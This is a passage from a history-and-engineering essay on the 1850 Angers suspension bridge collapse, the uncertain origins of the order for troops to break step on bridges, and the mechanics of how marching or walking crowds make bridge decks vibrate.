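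From the outside, the bridge had seemed in excellent condition. The commission first examined the lengths of cable torn out of the ground and found rust on a number of the wires. But sightseers had by then handled, twisted and snapped so many of them that the commission could not judge how far the damage went. It therefore had workmen open the passages as deep as they could to find the stumps still inside.

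The lime had shrunk away from the walls of the passages. Long cracks ran down the sides, and others cut across the filling as far as the cables. The lime paste had formed a loose sheath around the cables instead of sticking to them, probably because they had been vibrating. It had not soaked in between the wires anywhere, so the inside of each cable was unprotected. The ground and the masonry also flooded whenever the Maine rose. Some wires had rusted right through, especially opposite the cracks. In places the investigators could pull off pieces of rust a centimetre thick. If the wires were as thin as those at Tournon, a piece that size probably came from more than one wire.

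If the commission was right about how the lime sheath came loose, years of ordinary swaying under wind and traffic helped open the gap that let in water and led to the rust. A stiffer deck would have moved the cables less and might have kept the lime in place for longer.

Renaud dated the bridge to 1836 and wrote that rust had damaged its cables in fourteen years. The damage may have taken only eleven or twelve years, because the friends of the museum date the opening to 9 September 1838 and Bridgemeister dates it to 1839.

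At Broughton, the weak point was a bolt that critics thought too thin and badly forged. The builders at Angers had followed the accepted practice of their time, and the commission blamed that practice. It attributed the rust to "a structural fault in the system itself" (translation from Peters, quoted in Parisian Fields) and warned that the same thing was likely to happen wherever builders had used that system.

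### Renaud's argument

Renaud thought that people remembered the wrong cause of the collapse. At the École Polytechnique, the mathematician Paul Painlevé had taught him that even weak blows can make a structure's movement grow without limit if they keep time with it, and the bridge at Angers was the standard illustration. After reading the commission's report, Renaud accepted that the soldiers had been drawn into a common swaying step and that this had put considerable extra strain on the cables. But he argued that the extra strain was within the designers' margin of safety, and that the cables broke because rust had already eaten into them. He called rust the true cause and resonance a secondary one.

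Renaud gave no figures for the margin or for the extra strain. The day's events provide a rough test of his argument, because the same cables bore several different loads.

| | Weather | People on the deck | What the cables did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance party's crossing | Bad | A few | Held, with noticeable swaying |
| Empty bridge just before the battalion arrived | Storm | None | Held, with creaking |
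| Battalion's crossing, left bank | Storm | 487 | Held |
| Battalion's crossing, right bank | Storm | 487 | Broke |

The same rusted cables had held the bridge up in the storm a few minutes earlier, so rust alone did not bring it down that morning, though in time it probably would have. Jean Résal, who taught bridge engineering at the École des Ponts et Chaussées, wrote in a 1922 textbook that cables sealed in masonry this way eventually rusted through at the anchorage, and that several bridges had fallen as a result. A bridge in that state could fall under almost any load.

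The left-bank cables are the best evidence that the soldiers and the storm would not have destroyed a sound bridge. Until the first cable broke, the anchorages on the two banks were resisting roughly the same pull. The left-bank anchorages withstood it, as well as the jolt when the other end of the deck fell. They had been in the ground just as long and had presumably been filled with lime in the same way, so they were probably weaker than new, and new cables on the right bank should have held too. The comparison isn't exact, since a violently swaying bridge may briefly pull harder on one end than on the other, but it supports Renaud better than his own unquantified appeal to the margin of safety.

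The weight of the men supports the same conclusion. The swaying would have had to multiply the effect of that weight about six times to strain the cables as much as a crowd packed to Drewry's standard. French builders may have designed for a lighter crowd than Drewry's, in which case the true margin was smaller.

Several modern accounts add that two other battalions of the regiment had already crossed safely that day, though the extracts that Renaud published don't mention this. The claim is credible because Duban describes the third battalion as marching in its own column, and troops used the bridge often enough for the toll keepers to have standing instructions about them. If it is true, several hundred soldiers on the bridge were not enough to break its rusted cables either, at least before the storm reached its height.

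Renaud was right to put rust first to the extent that rust could eventually have destroyed the bridge without the soldiers, while the soldiers and the storm probably could not have destroyed it without the rust. His ranking is less useful for explaining why the bridge fell on 16 April rather than a year later, because the weight of the column and the violent swaying were as necessary as the rust for it to fall that day. He also accepted too quickly that the men had fallen into step. A full load of soldiers on weakened cables in a high wind can explain the collapse even if they had not.

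Renaud compared Angers with the suspension bridge at Montjean, on the Loire, where faulty workmanship at the cable ends had let rust attack the steel cables within eight years. He thought that bridge stayed up because its deck was so heavy that ordinary traffic added only a small percentage to the load. A cable that can hold a heavy empty deck will usually hold it with carts on it too. The deck at Angers was light, so a large body of troops increased the pull on the cables by a much larger proportion. The bridge held every day when nearly empty, but that was poor evidence that it could carry a battalion.

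### The trial and the inspections

The disaster caused an outcry across France, made worse by the political tensions of the Second Republic. The president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, came to Angers to show his sympathy. A trial followed in 1851. According to the friends of the museum, it was held quickly because of the public emotion and never clearly established who was responsible. Nobody blamed the engineers, because the bridge had met its specification and passed its acceptance tests. Duban's statement that only the commander was held responsible doesn't match this account, although he may have meant opinion within the army.

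The engineers' defence was partly sound. A load test on a new bridge shows that its cables are strong enough on that day, but not how they will age, and at Angers no later inspection could reach the part that was rusting. After the accident, Chaley gave up suspension bridges and turned to harbour works, notably at Nantes.

The commission's warning about the system had wider consequences than the trial. Engineers now had to suspect every bridge with sealed anchorages, and there were hundreds of them. In November 1850 a commission examined the Pont Louis-Philippe and the Pont de Constantine, suspension bridges in Paris, and recommended testing their cables and decks. In 1853 Louis Vicat, an authority on lime and cement, reported on the problems with sealed anchorages. Parisian Fields credits his work as the basis of the French method of sealing wire cables underground. The method had therefore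 failed in the part he knew best, although the builders at Angers reportedly used fat lime instead of the hydraulic lime it called for.

After several accidents, according to Résal's textbook, builders stopped burying the cables and rearranged the anchorages so that inspectors could reach every part of the cable at any time. They gave up on protecting it permanently. An exposed cable still rusts, but someone can see the rust and paint over it or replace the cable before it breaks. The safety of the bridge then depends partly on the quality of the inspections. *Les ponts suspendus en France* (Brignon and Gourmelon, 1989), a technical guide for the officials who look after these bridges, warns that a suspension bridge has few or no minor parts, and that a fault which looks trivial can eventually bring down the main structure.

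Builders also changed the cables. In the second half of the century, Ferdinand Arnodin replaced bundles of parallel wires with cables whose layers twisted in alternate directions. According to the departmental archives, this change began a second generation of French suspension bridges.

### The French retreat

France had led the world in wire suspension bridges, but after 1850 it almost stopped building them. The Angers collapse added to public distrust of suspension bridges, as did an earlier one at Great Yarmouth in England, where 79 people died in 1845 when the load on the deck shifted to one side. Angers was by far the worst disaster, and its bridge was by a famous designer.

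Accounts differ on how complete the halt was. Parisian Fields describes an official moratorium of twenty years, which a government decree lifted in May 1870. Bridgemeister calls it a "virtual moratorium". Readers commenting on the Parisian Fields article point out that France still built some suspension bridges in the 1850s and 1860s, including one over the Saône at Gray in 1862, though far fewer than the hundreds of the previous two decades. An absolute ban therefore seems unlikely. By 1870 the United States had taken the lead in wire suspension bridges, mainly through the work of John Roebling and of Charles Ellet, who had studied in Paris.

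Parisian Fields also attributes the disappearance of the Paris suspension bridges to the fear that followed Angers, but this is harder to show. The order to demolish the Pont Louis-Philippe came in August 1860, nearly ten years after its inspection, which is a long time to leave a bridge open if the authorities thought it might collapse. The bridge at Bercy was also replaced, although it hung from iron links on the British pattern and did not have the fault found at Angers. The growth of traffic may explain both decisions equally well.

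The retreat was temporary. Brignon and Gourmelon counted about two hundred suspension bridges in France in 1989, some from the nineteenth century. They attributed the later decline of the type to better foundations, steel frames and prestressed concrete. Cerema's *Instruction technique pour la surveillance et l'entretien des ouvrages d'art* (2021), the official manual for maintaining such structures, lists six suspension bridges in service in Maine-et-Loire, including one at Montjean and another across the Maine at Bouchemaine, a short way downstream from Angers.

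The city chose stone, which cost more but which people found reassuring after 1850. Work on a five-arch bridge began in 1851, and part of it collapsed during construction in 1854. Renaud's great-grandfather, an inspector general of bridges, was sent to supervise the strengthening of what remained, and the bridge opened in 1856. By the 1930s its first pier was sinking by about a centimetre a year. Renaud went to the archives to find out why and came across the commission's report. The present bridge replaced the stone one in 1960.

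## The order to break step

Most accounts of Broughton end with the British Army ordering its men to break step on bridges, so that each walks at his own pace. This is the best-known consequence of the collapse, but the order itself is surprisingly hard to find.

### The missing British order

According to Live Science, the army "reportedly" told soldiers after the accident to break stride on long bridges. London Remembers' *Albert Bridge*, a page about notices on a Thames bridge, repeats the story without the "reportedly". Neither quotes the order or gives its date, number or issuing office. The sources usually cited for it are Alan Smith's article in the Manchester Evening News, published 144 years after the collapse, and a 1993 university textbook on differential equations. Neither the order nor a British drill book of the 1830s containing the rule has come to light.

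If breaking step on bridges was a permanent rule, it might appear in the army's standing regulations. The 1868 edition, reproduced online as *The Queen's Regulations 1868* (2018), has sixteen paragraphs on marches. They cover drunkenness, billets, rear guards and the closing of the officers' mess, but not crossing bridges. One would even have discouraged caution on a bridge, since it required officers to preserve "the compact order of a column of march" and prevent irregular intervals. A few pages later, the instructions for weekly winter marches required young officers to study bridges, along with roads, rivers and canals, as features that might help or hinder troops in war.

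These regulations were detailed enough to cover the upkeep of beer pumps in canteens, so the omission is some evidence, though not decisive, that no general order was issued 37 years earlier. The opening paragraph on marches refers officers to a separate drill book, the *Field Exercise*, where a rule about step would belong. Military handbooks also had rules for troops crossing temporary bridges, and the instruction may have started among engineers.

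The infantry didn't need a new movement to break step. The Diehards' *Manoeuvres Spring Drills, Field days and Route Marching*, an article on Victorian drill, says that men on the march kept silent and in step until their commanding officer called "march at ease", and took up the step again at "attention". American forces have a similar way of marching called "route step", which Marine Corps Recruit Depot San Diego's *DI School Teach Backs Verbatim*, a set of scripts for drill instructors, lists alongside marching at ease. A British officer worried about a bridge could therefore have put his men out of step with a command they already knew. Perhaps officers began doing this after Broughton, and later writers turned the habit into an order. This is a guess, but it would explain why the order is well known but never quoted.

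The Victorian drill also shows why the order has to come early. A marching battalion was too long for one voice to reach everyone, so each captain repeated the command loudly enough for the next to hear. The rear could therefore still be in step after the front had broken step. If the commander waited until the head of the column was on the bridge, the last companies might arrive in step, particularly in bad weather. The commission at Angers was similarly unsure whether the sections at the back had broken step.

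### French custom and French regulation

The French evidence is better, although it also has a gap. According to the commission's 1850 report, the toll keeper at Angers was following custom ("suivant l'usage") when he asked the lieutenant-colonel to have his men break step, so the request was not prompted by that morning's storm. Renaud added in the *Bulletin du P.C.M.* that people already knew from experience that troops marching in step were dangerous to such bridges. The army had no precise instruction on the subject, a point on which Duban agreed with the commission, although he disagreed with it about much else.

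Before 1850, civilians were responsible for the rule in France, at least at Angers, and an officer was free to ignore them. The custom can't have been very old, because the country's first large wire bridge had opened only in 1825. It's unclear from the surviving accounts whether the news from Broughton inspired it or French bridge keepers had learned it by watching their own bridges.

Breaking step became a military rule after 1850. Renaud wrote in 1937 that, since the disaster, army regulations had strictly required commanders to have their men break step on approaching *ouvrages d'art*, the French engineers' term for bridges, viaducts and similar structures. The rule therefore covered far more than suspension bridges. According to the Musée du Génie, the regulations on close-order drill prescribed "more explicitly" that troops should change to a step without cadence before going on to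 a bridge. "More explicitly" implies that an earlier instruction existed, which fits a little awkwardly with the claim that there had been no regulation. The museum may have been thinking of the custom of breaking step.

Renaud and the museum don't give the year of the new regulation or quote its text. Duban is the most useful witness to its date. His memoirs cover his service from 1848 to 1887, and he wrote that troops had broken step on bridges ever since the accident. He made errors about the bridge at Angers, which he may have crossed only once, but he must have followed this routine many times. The French practice therefore probably dates from soon after 1850 and almost certainly from before 1887.

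The army seems to have made the rule compulsory because people mistakenly believed that the battalion had marched across in step. If the commission was right, the lieutenant-colonel had already ordered the men to break step, as the new regulation would require, and the bridge still collapsed.

### Notices at Niagara and in London

The most detailed surviving version of the rule comes from a notice at the entrance to the railway suspension bridge that John Roebling built across the Niagara gorge. The bridge was 825 feet long, with a roadway on the lower deck and a railway above. According to the Brock University Library, the lower deck opened in 1854 and the upper in 1855, and the bridge was used until 1897. The photographer Samuel Mason included the notice in a stereoscopic card for tourists, probably in the 1870s, and *Marching to the Sound of a Silent Drummer* (Brubaker, 2015) transcribes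 it from the card.

The notice set a fine of $50 to $100 for crossing in formation, marching to music or walking in step. It also required any group of men to be "ordered and kept out of step". The word "kept" suggests that whoever drafted the notice knew that men can drift back into step. Bands could play on the bridge only if the musicians were sitting in wagons or carriages. The notice also set fines of $5 for each horse driven faster than a walk and $5 for stopping longer than necessary. Trains on the upper deck could go no faster than 5 miles an hour, according to Grace's Guide's *Niagara Bridge*.

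Marching in step therefore cost ten to twenty times as much as trotting a horse. The owners may have thought that marching in step was that much more dangerous, or that a regiment could pay more than a carter.

The rule about bands stopped the musicians themselves from marching, but it didn't deny walkers a common signal, because people on foot can hear a band in a wagon. The separate ban on marching to music was needed for everyone else.

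The notice on the Albert Bridge in London, which opened in 1873, is much shorter and mentions no fine: "All troops must break step when marching over this bridge." The present signs carry the name of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, which has existed only since 1965, although they may have replaced earlier ones. Brubaker takes the sign for a nineteenth-century response to public worry about bridges, which could be true only of an earlier sign. The usual explanation for the signs is that Chelsea Barracks stood nearby from 1862 until 2008. London Remembers points out that the army's general order should have made such notices unnecessary. A notice can still be a useful reminder, but it is not evidence that the order was ever issued.

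*Vibration serviceability of footbridges under human-induced excitation* (Živanović, Pavic and Reynolds, 2005), a review of some 200 publications on how people make footbridges vibrate, attributes notices of this kind to Broughton. Broughton may have prompted some of the notices, but Angers seems at least as likely to have worried the owners of the Niagara bridge. The Angers collapse was far deadlier, and the Niagara bridge opened only five years after it, compared with 24 years after Broughton.

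At Angers, Niagara and the Albert Bridge, the documented request to break step came from whoever ran the bridge. They had reason to ask, since the owner would have to pay for a replacement and the people who worked on the bridge knew how much it moved. An officer passing through would not have known. A general army order also covers bridges without a toll keeper or a notice, but it applies equally to a stone arch and a light wire footbridge.

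### What breaking step changes

Armies drill soldiers to make them act together. In the foreword to the British manual *Ceremonial for the Army* (2017; Ministry of Defence, 2018), Field Marshal Alexander wrote that men at drill "tend to lose their individuality" and learn to obey orders "as one man". The manual allows the commander to use loudspeakers, radio, visual signals or a bugle note for movements that the whole parade must make at the same moment. To break step, soldiers have to set this training aside for a while, and those who have spent months learning to step together may fall back into step without noticing.

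The order to break step changes only when the men's feet land, so that much of their pushing cancels out. They still step at roughly the same rate, because most people are comfortable walking at a similar pace. If the deck bounces at about that pace, the men still push at close to its rate, but they no longer push together.

The order to break step changes the timing of the men's steps but not their weight. By Drewry's figures for Broughton, each anchor bolt would still have carried about 37 tons with the riflemen on the deck, twice what he thought safe. The order also has no effect on the wind or on rust in a buried cable. If the deck is already swaying for some other reason, the order can't stop it, and the swaying may bring the men back into step, as the commission supposed had happened at Angers.

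Bridge keepers and engineers had other precautions, which people often lump together with breaking step although they work differently.

| Precaution | Where it appears | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking step | Angers, Niagara, Albert Bridge | The number of feet that land together |
| Keeping distances between groups | Angers | The weight on the deck at one time |
| No marching to music | Niagara | A common signal for the step |
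| Horses at a walk | Niagara | The force of each hoof |
| No unnecessary stopping | Niagara | The weight that collects on the deck |
| No more than 50 men marching in step | Drewry's advice for a footbridge at Geneva | The weight and the combined push |

Keeping the soldiers farther apart would probably have helped more at Angers than breaking step. Halving the number of men on the deck would have halved the added weight and left far fewer bodies to catch the wind, whether or not anyone was in step.

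The precautions can overlap. British troops marching at ease could open their ranks and loosen their files, so a single command both broke their step and spread them out. If a bridge then moved less, an observer could not have told which change was responsible.

### Ostrava, St Petersburg and Great Yarmouth

Two later collapses are often cited alongside Broughton and Angers as examples of resonance under troops. In September 1886 a chain bridge at Ostrava, then in Austria-Hungary, fell while lancers were crossing it. In early 1905 the Egyptian Bridge in St Petersburg, a chain bridge over the Fontanka, fell under a squadron of Guards cavalry.

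In both cases the soldiers were on horseback. A rider can't make a horse keep step with its neighbours, and Robert Stevenson had pointed out in 1821 that mounted troops disturbed a bridge less than infantry because horses step irregularly. The order to break step applies to soldiers on foot, so it could not have saved either bridge, and neither collapse counts as a failure of the rule.

Resonance is possible under cavalry, since horses at a steady trot strike the ground rhythmically. Establishing it would require knowing how fast the hooves were landing and how fast the deck naturally bounced, and the popular accounts give neither figure. A simpler possibility is that a heavy moving load broke a worn or flawed chain, which can happen without any matching of rhythms. A horse and rider weigh at least half a ton, several times as much as a foot soldier with his pack, and the Egyptian Bridge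 was almost eighty years old. Until someone produces better evidence, both collapses belong in the list of old chain bridges that failed under load.

Databases of bridge failures do not solve this problem, because they reduce each case to a few words from earlier books. The Bridge Owners' Forum records no injuries at Angers, although many survivors were hurt. A count of marching collapses based on such entries would include Angers, where the men had probably been told to break step, and might include Ostrava and St Petersburg.

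Bridges also fell under people who weren't marching. At Great Yarmouth in 1845, several hundred people crowded on to a suspension bridge to watch a circus clown come up the river in a barrel pulled by four geese. One of the rods holding up the deck snapped, then others did, and one side of the bridge tipped into the water. Brubaker puts the death toll at 79, whereas nobody died at Broughton, the best-documented collapse under men marching in step. Živanović and colleagues mention a timber footbridge that collapsed in 1154 under a crowd that had come to greet an archbishop. Breaking step would not have helped at Great Yarmouth or on the footbridge.

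### Whether the rule has prevented collapses

Marching soldiers hardly ever brought bridges down before the rule existed, so the absence of such collapses now is weak evidence that it works. With Angers and the cavalry cases set aside, Broughton is the only collapse described here that marching in step probably triggered, and its anchor bolts were already dangerously overloaded.

With so few cases, even a long period without a collapse proves little. Suppose such collapses happened at random, once every twenty years on average. Twenty years would then pass without one about 37 per cent of the time, even if breaking step had no effect. Sixty years without one would be stronger evidence that the risk had fallen, since chance alone would produce such a gap only about 5 per cent of the time. But the cause might not be the order to break step, because bridges also changed. French builders nearly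 stopped putting up suspension bridges after 1850, and later ones had anchorages that inspectors could reach and, as the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire describe, Arnodin's improved cables.

A historian could do better with records of crossings, by comparing troops who crossed similar bridges in step with troops who crossed them out of step, or armies that adopted the rule at different dates. The historian would need the number of safe crossings as well as collapses, and few officers would have recorded a safe crossing. The historian would also need some idea of how often officers obeyed the rule. The fines at Niagara suggest that the owners there did not assume people would obey.

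The case for the rule therefore has to rest on mechanics, and it is still a good one. Marching in step combines the men's pushes, and breaking step takes a column almost no effort, so an officer doesn't need proof of past collapses to give the order on a light bridge. But the order deals with only the easiest part of the problem. If he then sends a full battalion across in a gale, the bridge still has to bear the men's weight and the force of the wind.

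On modern footbridges the rule mostly protects people's comfort. Živanović and colleagues report that engineers generally think vibration caused by people is usually a problem of serviceability (how pleasant and practical a bridge is to use) and seldom one of strength. People can feel movements as small as a thousandth of a millimetre, and they start to complain long before the structure is in danger. This should give them warning, but they have to heed it. The riflemen at Broughton felt the deck vibrate and tried to increase the vibration, and Duban's advance party joked about the swaying at Angers.

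An experiment could show more about the order's effect than the history does. The same company of soldiers could cross the same bridge several times in step and several times out of step, while instruments recorded the movement of the deck and the pull on the anchorages. The difference between the two sets of measurements would show how much load the order removes. Engineers could then compare that load with the spare strength of old bridges and estimate how many the order might have saved.

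## How much force people in step put on a bridge

Engineers at Virginia Tech have run a similar experiment on a modern steel footbridge, first with volunteers who walked to a metronome and later with cadets trained in drill. Some arithmetic about how footsteps add up makes their results easier to follow.

A person standing still presses on a bridge deck with a constant force equal to their weight. A walker's body rises and falls with each step, so the force swings above and below that weight. Researchers have measured these swings by having people walk over plates that record force, and Živanović and colleagues collected many of the results. At two steps a second, the main swing is about 40 per cent of the walker's weight. Smaller swings of about 10 per cent each come at two and three times the step rate. Engineers call these components harmonics. The walker also pushes sideways, with a force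 of only about 4 per cent of their weight. The sideways push repeats at half the step rate because the left and right feet push in opposite directions.

Most people walk at about this rate without drill. Matsumoto and colleagues timed 505 walkers, who averaged 2.0 steps a second, with about two-thirds within 0.17 of that. The British Army's quick march is also two paces a second, with an exaggerated heel strike, according to *The Effects of British Army Footwear on Ground Reaction Force*. Modern drill therefore hardly changes a soldier's cadence.

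### Adding up the steps

If N people push equally hard and at the same rate, an arrow can represent each person's push. The arrow's length F is the strength of the push, and its direction shows when in the cycle the push peaks, like the hand of a clock. With the arrows laid end to end, the distance from start to finish is the strength of the combined push. If everyone marches in step, the arrows all point the same way and the distance is N × F.

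If everyone steps at a random moment, the arrows point in random directions and the path wanders. The square of the distance R is then

R² = NF² + 2F² Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where θ is the direction of each arrow and the sum runs over every pair of people. The cosines are as often negative as positive, so over many crossings they average out to zero. That leaves NF², and its square root gives a typical push of √N × F.

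If all 74 riflemen at Broughton had been on the deck together, their combined push would have been 74 times one man's in step and about 8.6 times one man's out of step. For the 483 men of the battalion at Angers, the figures would be 483 and 22, so breaking step reduces the push more for a larger column.

The square root is a typical value, and the combined push is sometimes larger because random steps coincide. But for 74 people stepping at random, it exceeds twice the typical value only about 2 per cent of the time.

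Real groups usually fall between the two extremes. The cosine for each pair is also the correlation between their pushes, which is 1 if they are perfectly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. If the average correlation across pairs is ρ, the combined push is F√(N + N(N − 1)ρ). With a correlation of only 0.1, 74 men push about 25 times as hard as one man, nearly three times as hard as they would if they stepped independently. At the same correlation, 483 men push about 154 times as hard as one man, seven times as hard as they would independently. A slight tendency to step together therefore increases the push by a larger factor in a bigger group.

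### Resonance in numbers

The simplest model of a bouncing deck is a single mass on a spring. Engineers describe its damping by a ratio, ζ, which is 0 if the deck would bounce for ever and 1 if it would settle after a knock without bouncing. According to Živanović and colleagues, engineers in the mid-1940s believed that no bridge had a ratio below about 1.6 per cent. But modern steel bridges, which have less friction in their joints than older structures, regularly have 0.5 per cent or less.

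When a push repeats at the deck's natural frequency, the spring's force and the deck's inertia cancel, and only damping limits the movement. The deck ends up moving 1/(2ζ) times as far as it would under a steady force of the same size, where ζ is the damping ratio. With 2 per cent damping, that is 25 times as far.

The movement takes time to build up. After n steps, it has reached a share of its final size equal to 1 − exp(−2πζn). With 2 per cent damping (ζ = 0.02), that share is 12 per cent after one step, 72 per cent after ten and 90 per cent after eighteen. The cadence also has to be close to the natural frequency. If it is 10 per cent lower, the amplification falls from 25 to about 5.

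No surviving account gives the natural frequency of either bridge, but Drewry's measurements allow a rough estimate for Broughton. If the deck had no stiffness of its own, its slowest up-and-down motion, in which one half rises while the other sinks, would have a frequency of √(g/8d), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the dip of the chains. This frequency doesn't depend on the span or the weight. A dip of 12½ feet gives 0.57 cycles a second, far slower than a march. The deck could also have moved in a larger number of shorter waves at higher frequencies, some of them close to two cycles a second. But a column spread evenly along the deck presses on the rising and sinking parts alike, so it drives such waves weakly.

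This worked example assumes a worse case, in which the whole deck bounces together at exactly the men's cadence. Sixty men weighing 4.8 tons in total cross a 44-metre span, about the length of Broughton, at two steps a second. Each man pushes with 40 per cent of his weight and takes about 59 steps of 75 centimetres to cross. These values and the damping ratios in the table are illustrative. The extra load is the steady weight that would pull on the chains as hard as the bouncing does when the deck is at its lowest point.

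| Damping ratio | Amplification | Steps to reach 90% of full movement | Extra load in step (tons) | Extra load out of step (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 37 | 96 | 12 |
| 2% | 25 | 18 | 48 | 6 |
| 5% | 10 | 7 | 19 | 2.5 |

The out-of-step figures are too high because they assume that all the men keep the same cadence after breaking step. With 2 per cent damping, the deck responds strongly only to cadences within about 2 per cent of its natural frequency. Fewer than one in five of Matsumoto's walkers would have a cadence in that band. Breaking step scatters the men's timing, and if it also lets them return to their own pace, it takes most of them away from resonance.

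The in-step figures for light damping are impossible. At Broughton, the bridge and the men together weighed 48 tons. For the extra load to equal that weight, the deck would have to accelerate up and down at the acceleration of gravity. The planks would fall away from the soldiers' boots at the top of each bounce, and nobody could march on such a deck. Something that the simple model leaves out has to limit the movement before then.

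### Rohrs's hanging chain

J. H. Rohrs ran into a similar limit in 1852. According to Scientific American, he concluded that troops tramping in time were "dangerous in the extreme" if their rhythm matched any rhythm at which the chain could vibrate. The vibration would then keep growing until his equations no longer described it, and the chain would divide into sections separated by points that did not move up or down.

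Rohrs's conclusion, as reported, does not account for damping. In the simple model without damping, each step adds about π times the movement that a steady push of the same size would cause, so the 59 steps in the worked example would magnify that movement about 185 times. With 2 per cent damping, the magnification levels off at 25 times. Rohrs was right that steps matching the bridge's natural frequency are dangerous, but he exaggerated how far the movement could grow. Decades later, Renaud's teacher Painlevé still described it as growing without limit.

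Rohrs's work on the chain's ends was more useful to a builder, as it showed that a slight vibration would increase the tension by a comparatively large amount if the chain had no play where it hung from its supports. The rollers on the Union Bridge allowed such play, while the short links at Broughton allowed only a little. He also thought that ordinary loads crossing a long-span bridge would cause no noticeable vibration if nobody tramped in time, though gusts of wind along the platform might. He had no measurements of how a column of men affects a deck.

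### Tests with paced groups

The Virginia Tech footbridge in Blacksburg is about 36 metres long, with two steel trusses and a concrete floor. Its lowest vertical natural frequency is 4.08 cycles a second. For *Vibration Response of a Footbridge Due to Pedestrians' Movements* (2019), Setareh, Kadam and Bukhari had groups of 1, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32 volunteers cross it to a metronome at 110, 115 and 122 steps a minute, and also at random. They chose 122 steps a minute, or 2.03 a second, because it is almost exactly half the natural frequency, so the ripple in the walkers' force at twice the step rate would match that frequency.

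They divided each group's vibration by that of one person walking at the same pace. This ratio would equal the number of people if the effects of their steps added perfectly, and its square root if their steps were independent. At 110 and 115 steps a minute, the ratio kept rising as the group grew. At 122, it began to fall when the group exceeded eight people. The deck still shook far more at 122 than at the other paces, so resonance had a large effect, but the vibration grew much less than in proportion to the group.

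Earlier tests had come closer to perfect addition. In *Vibration Serviceability Issues of Slender Footbridges* (2016), Setareh found that groups walking in unison at a slow or normal pace produced a ratio of only about the square root of their number, but the ratio came closer to the number itself when their pace approached the bridge's natural frequency. In *Study of the Group Effects on the Vibration Serviceability of Slender Footbridges* (2017), Setareh again measured almost full addition for small groups in step at the natural frequency, and less for larger groups.

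The closest test to a military column came in 2019, when 30 cadets from the university's regimental band made 72 passes over the footbridge at Blacksburg. Sensors at the centre recorded the vibration while the cadets marched in unison, for comparison with people walking normally. Summing up earlier research, Setareh told Virginia Tech (2019) that vibrations do not increase in proportion to the number of people, mainly because their bodies interact with the bridge. He hoped the cadets would help explain this effect. In *Vibration Response due to Group Movements on a Footbridge*, Setareh (2022) compared groups marching in unison with groups walking at random and proposed an equation that designers could use for the ratio.

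In these tests, small groups in step at the right pace produced a vertical force close to the sum of their individual pushes. Popular Science's *We'd rather that bridges never wobbled—but here's why they do* says the evidence does not support the idea that perfectly synchronised marching could start a bridge moving. The tests contradict that claim for vertical bouncing, though it may be fair for sideways wobbling.

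The results apply less certainly to old suspension bridges, because the tests measured how much a stiff modern deck shook, not the pull on a chain or an anchor bolt.

### Why groups fall short of perfect addition

People don't keep perfect time. If each person's steps stray from the beat by about a twentieth of a second, a large group's main push, at two a second, is still 82 per cent as strong as it would be in perfect time. The faster ripple, at four a second, falls to 45 per cent because the same errors take up twice as much of its cycle. Živanović and colleagues cite Eriksson's conclusion that people can synchronise the main push of their steps almost perfectly but not the faster ripples. In another experiment they describe, 32 people on a stiff floor shook it about as much as one person whose faster ripples matched the floor's natural frequency.

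The Blacksburg footbridge responded to the ripple at twice the step rate. A deck that bounced at two cycles a second would respond to the main swing, which is larger and easier to synchronise, so the Blacksburg results probably understate how much a well-drilled column could shake such a deck. Timing errors may also explain why Setareh's groups, walking in unison away from resonance, multiplied one walker's effect by only the square root of their number. The bridge may have responded mostly to faster ripples, which the walkers could not synchronise.

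A common signal helps people keep in step only if it reaches everyone at nearly the same moment. Sound takes about an eighth of a second, or a quarter of the time between steps, to travel 44 metres. On a bridge as long as the one at Angers, men at the opposite end from a drum would hear it 0.3 seconds late. If they followed it by ear alone, they would step nearly opposite to the men beside the drum, and the two groups' pushes would partly cancel. Soldiers can correct for this by watching the men in front. Ebrahimpour and Fitts found that two people jumping to the same audio signal kept better time when they could see each other than when they faced opposite ways.

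The walkers' bodies also absorb energy. A standing person behaves somewhat like a heavily damped weight on a spring. Živanović and colleagues report one set of measurements in which the body had a natural frequency of 5.24 cycles a second and a damping ratio of 39 per cent, many times that of a bridge. Setareh and colleagues thought this absorption was the main reason their ratio fell as the group grew, and that loss of timing contributed less. Their bridge, at 4.08 cycles a second, was fairly close to the body's own frequency. A deck bouncing at two cycles a second would be further from it, so the men on it would probably absorb less.

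People push less hard on a moving floor than on solid ground. On two real footbridges, Pimentel found that the main swing and first ripple of the force were considerably smaller than published values from rigid surfaces.

Sideways pushes also add up imperfectly. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) lists tests at the Simone de Beauvoir footbridge in Paris in which some walkers deliberately kept step. The deck swayed by 3 centimetres with 20 people in step in a crowd of 80 to 100, and by 6 centimetres with 60 in step, so tripling the number in step only doubled the sway.

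### Walkers on a swaying deck

The arithmetic so far assumes that people don't respond to the deck's motion. Plus' *millennial wobbles* distinguishes marching soldiers, who add energy to an up-and-down motion without changing how they walk, from people whose walk changes because the deck is swaying. The riflemen at Broughton don't fit the distinction well, because they adjusted their steps on purpose to make the bridge bounce.

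People can also fall into step with a moving deck without meaning to, and sideways movement causes this more easily than vertical movement. Bachmann and Ammann reported that people may start to step with a vertical movement once it reaches about 10 millimetres. Živanović and colleagues reported that a lone walker had about a 40 per cent chance of adapting to a platform that moved sideways by only 5 millimetres, once a second. Walkers constantly correct their balance from side to side, so even a small sideways movement affects where and when they put their feet.

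Most of the modern data come from London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed under crowds when it opened in 2000. According to Physics World, Steven Strogatz and colleagues modelled the pedestrians in 2004 as oscillators that influenced one another through the deck. Once a bridge begins to sway, people fall into step with it to keep their balance, which unintentionally amplifies the sway. The commission at Angers had proposed nearly the same explanation in 1850.

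Belykh and colleagues argue that people usually fall into step after the sway has begun to grow, and that it grows because the deck's movement changes how hard each person pushes sideways. When two people plant opposite feet at the same moment, their sideways pushes cancel. But if the deck moves left while their feet are down, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The pushes no longer cancel, and the difference acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

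On average, each walker adds a little energy to the sway, whatever the timing of their steps. This has the same effect as reducing the bridge's damping. If the empty bridge has damping c₀ and each walker removes an average amount s, the damping with N people on the deck is c₀ − Ns. It reaches zero when N equals c₀/s, and with more people than that, any small sway grows.

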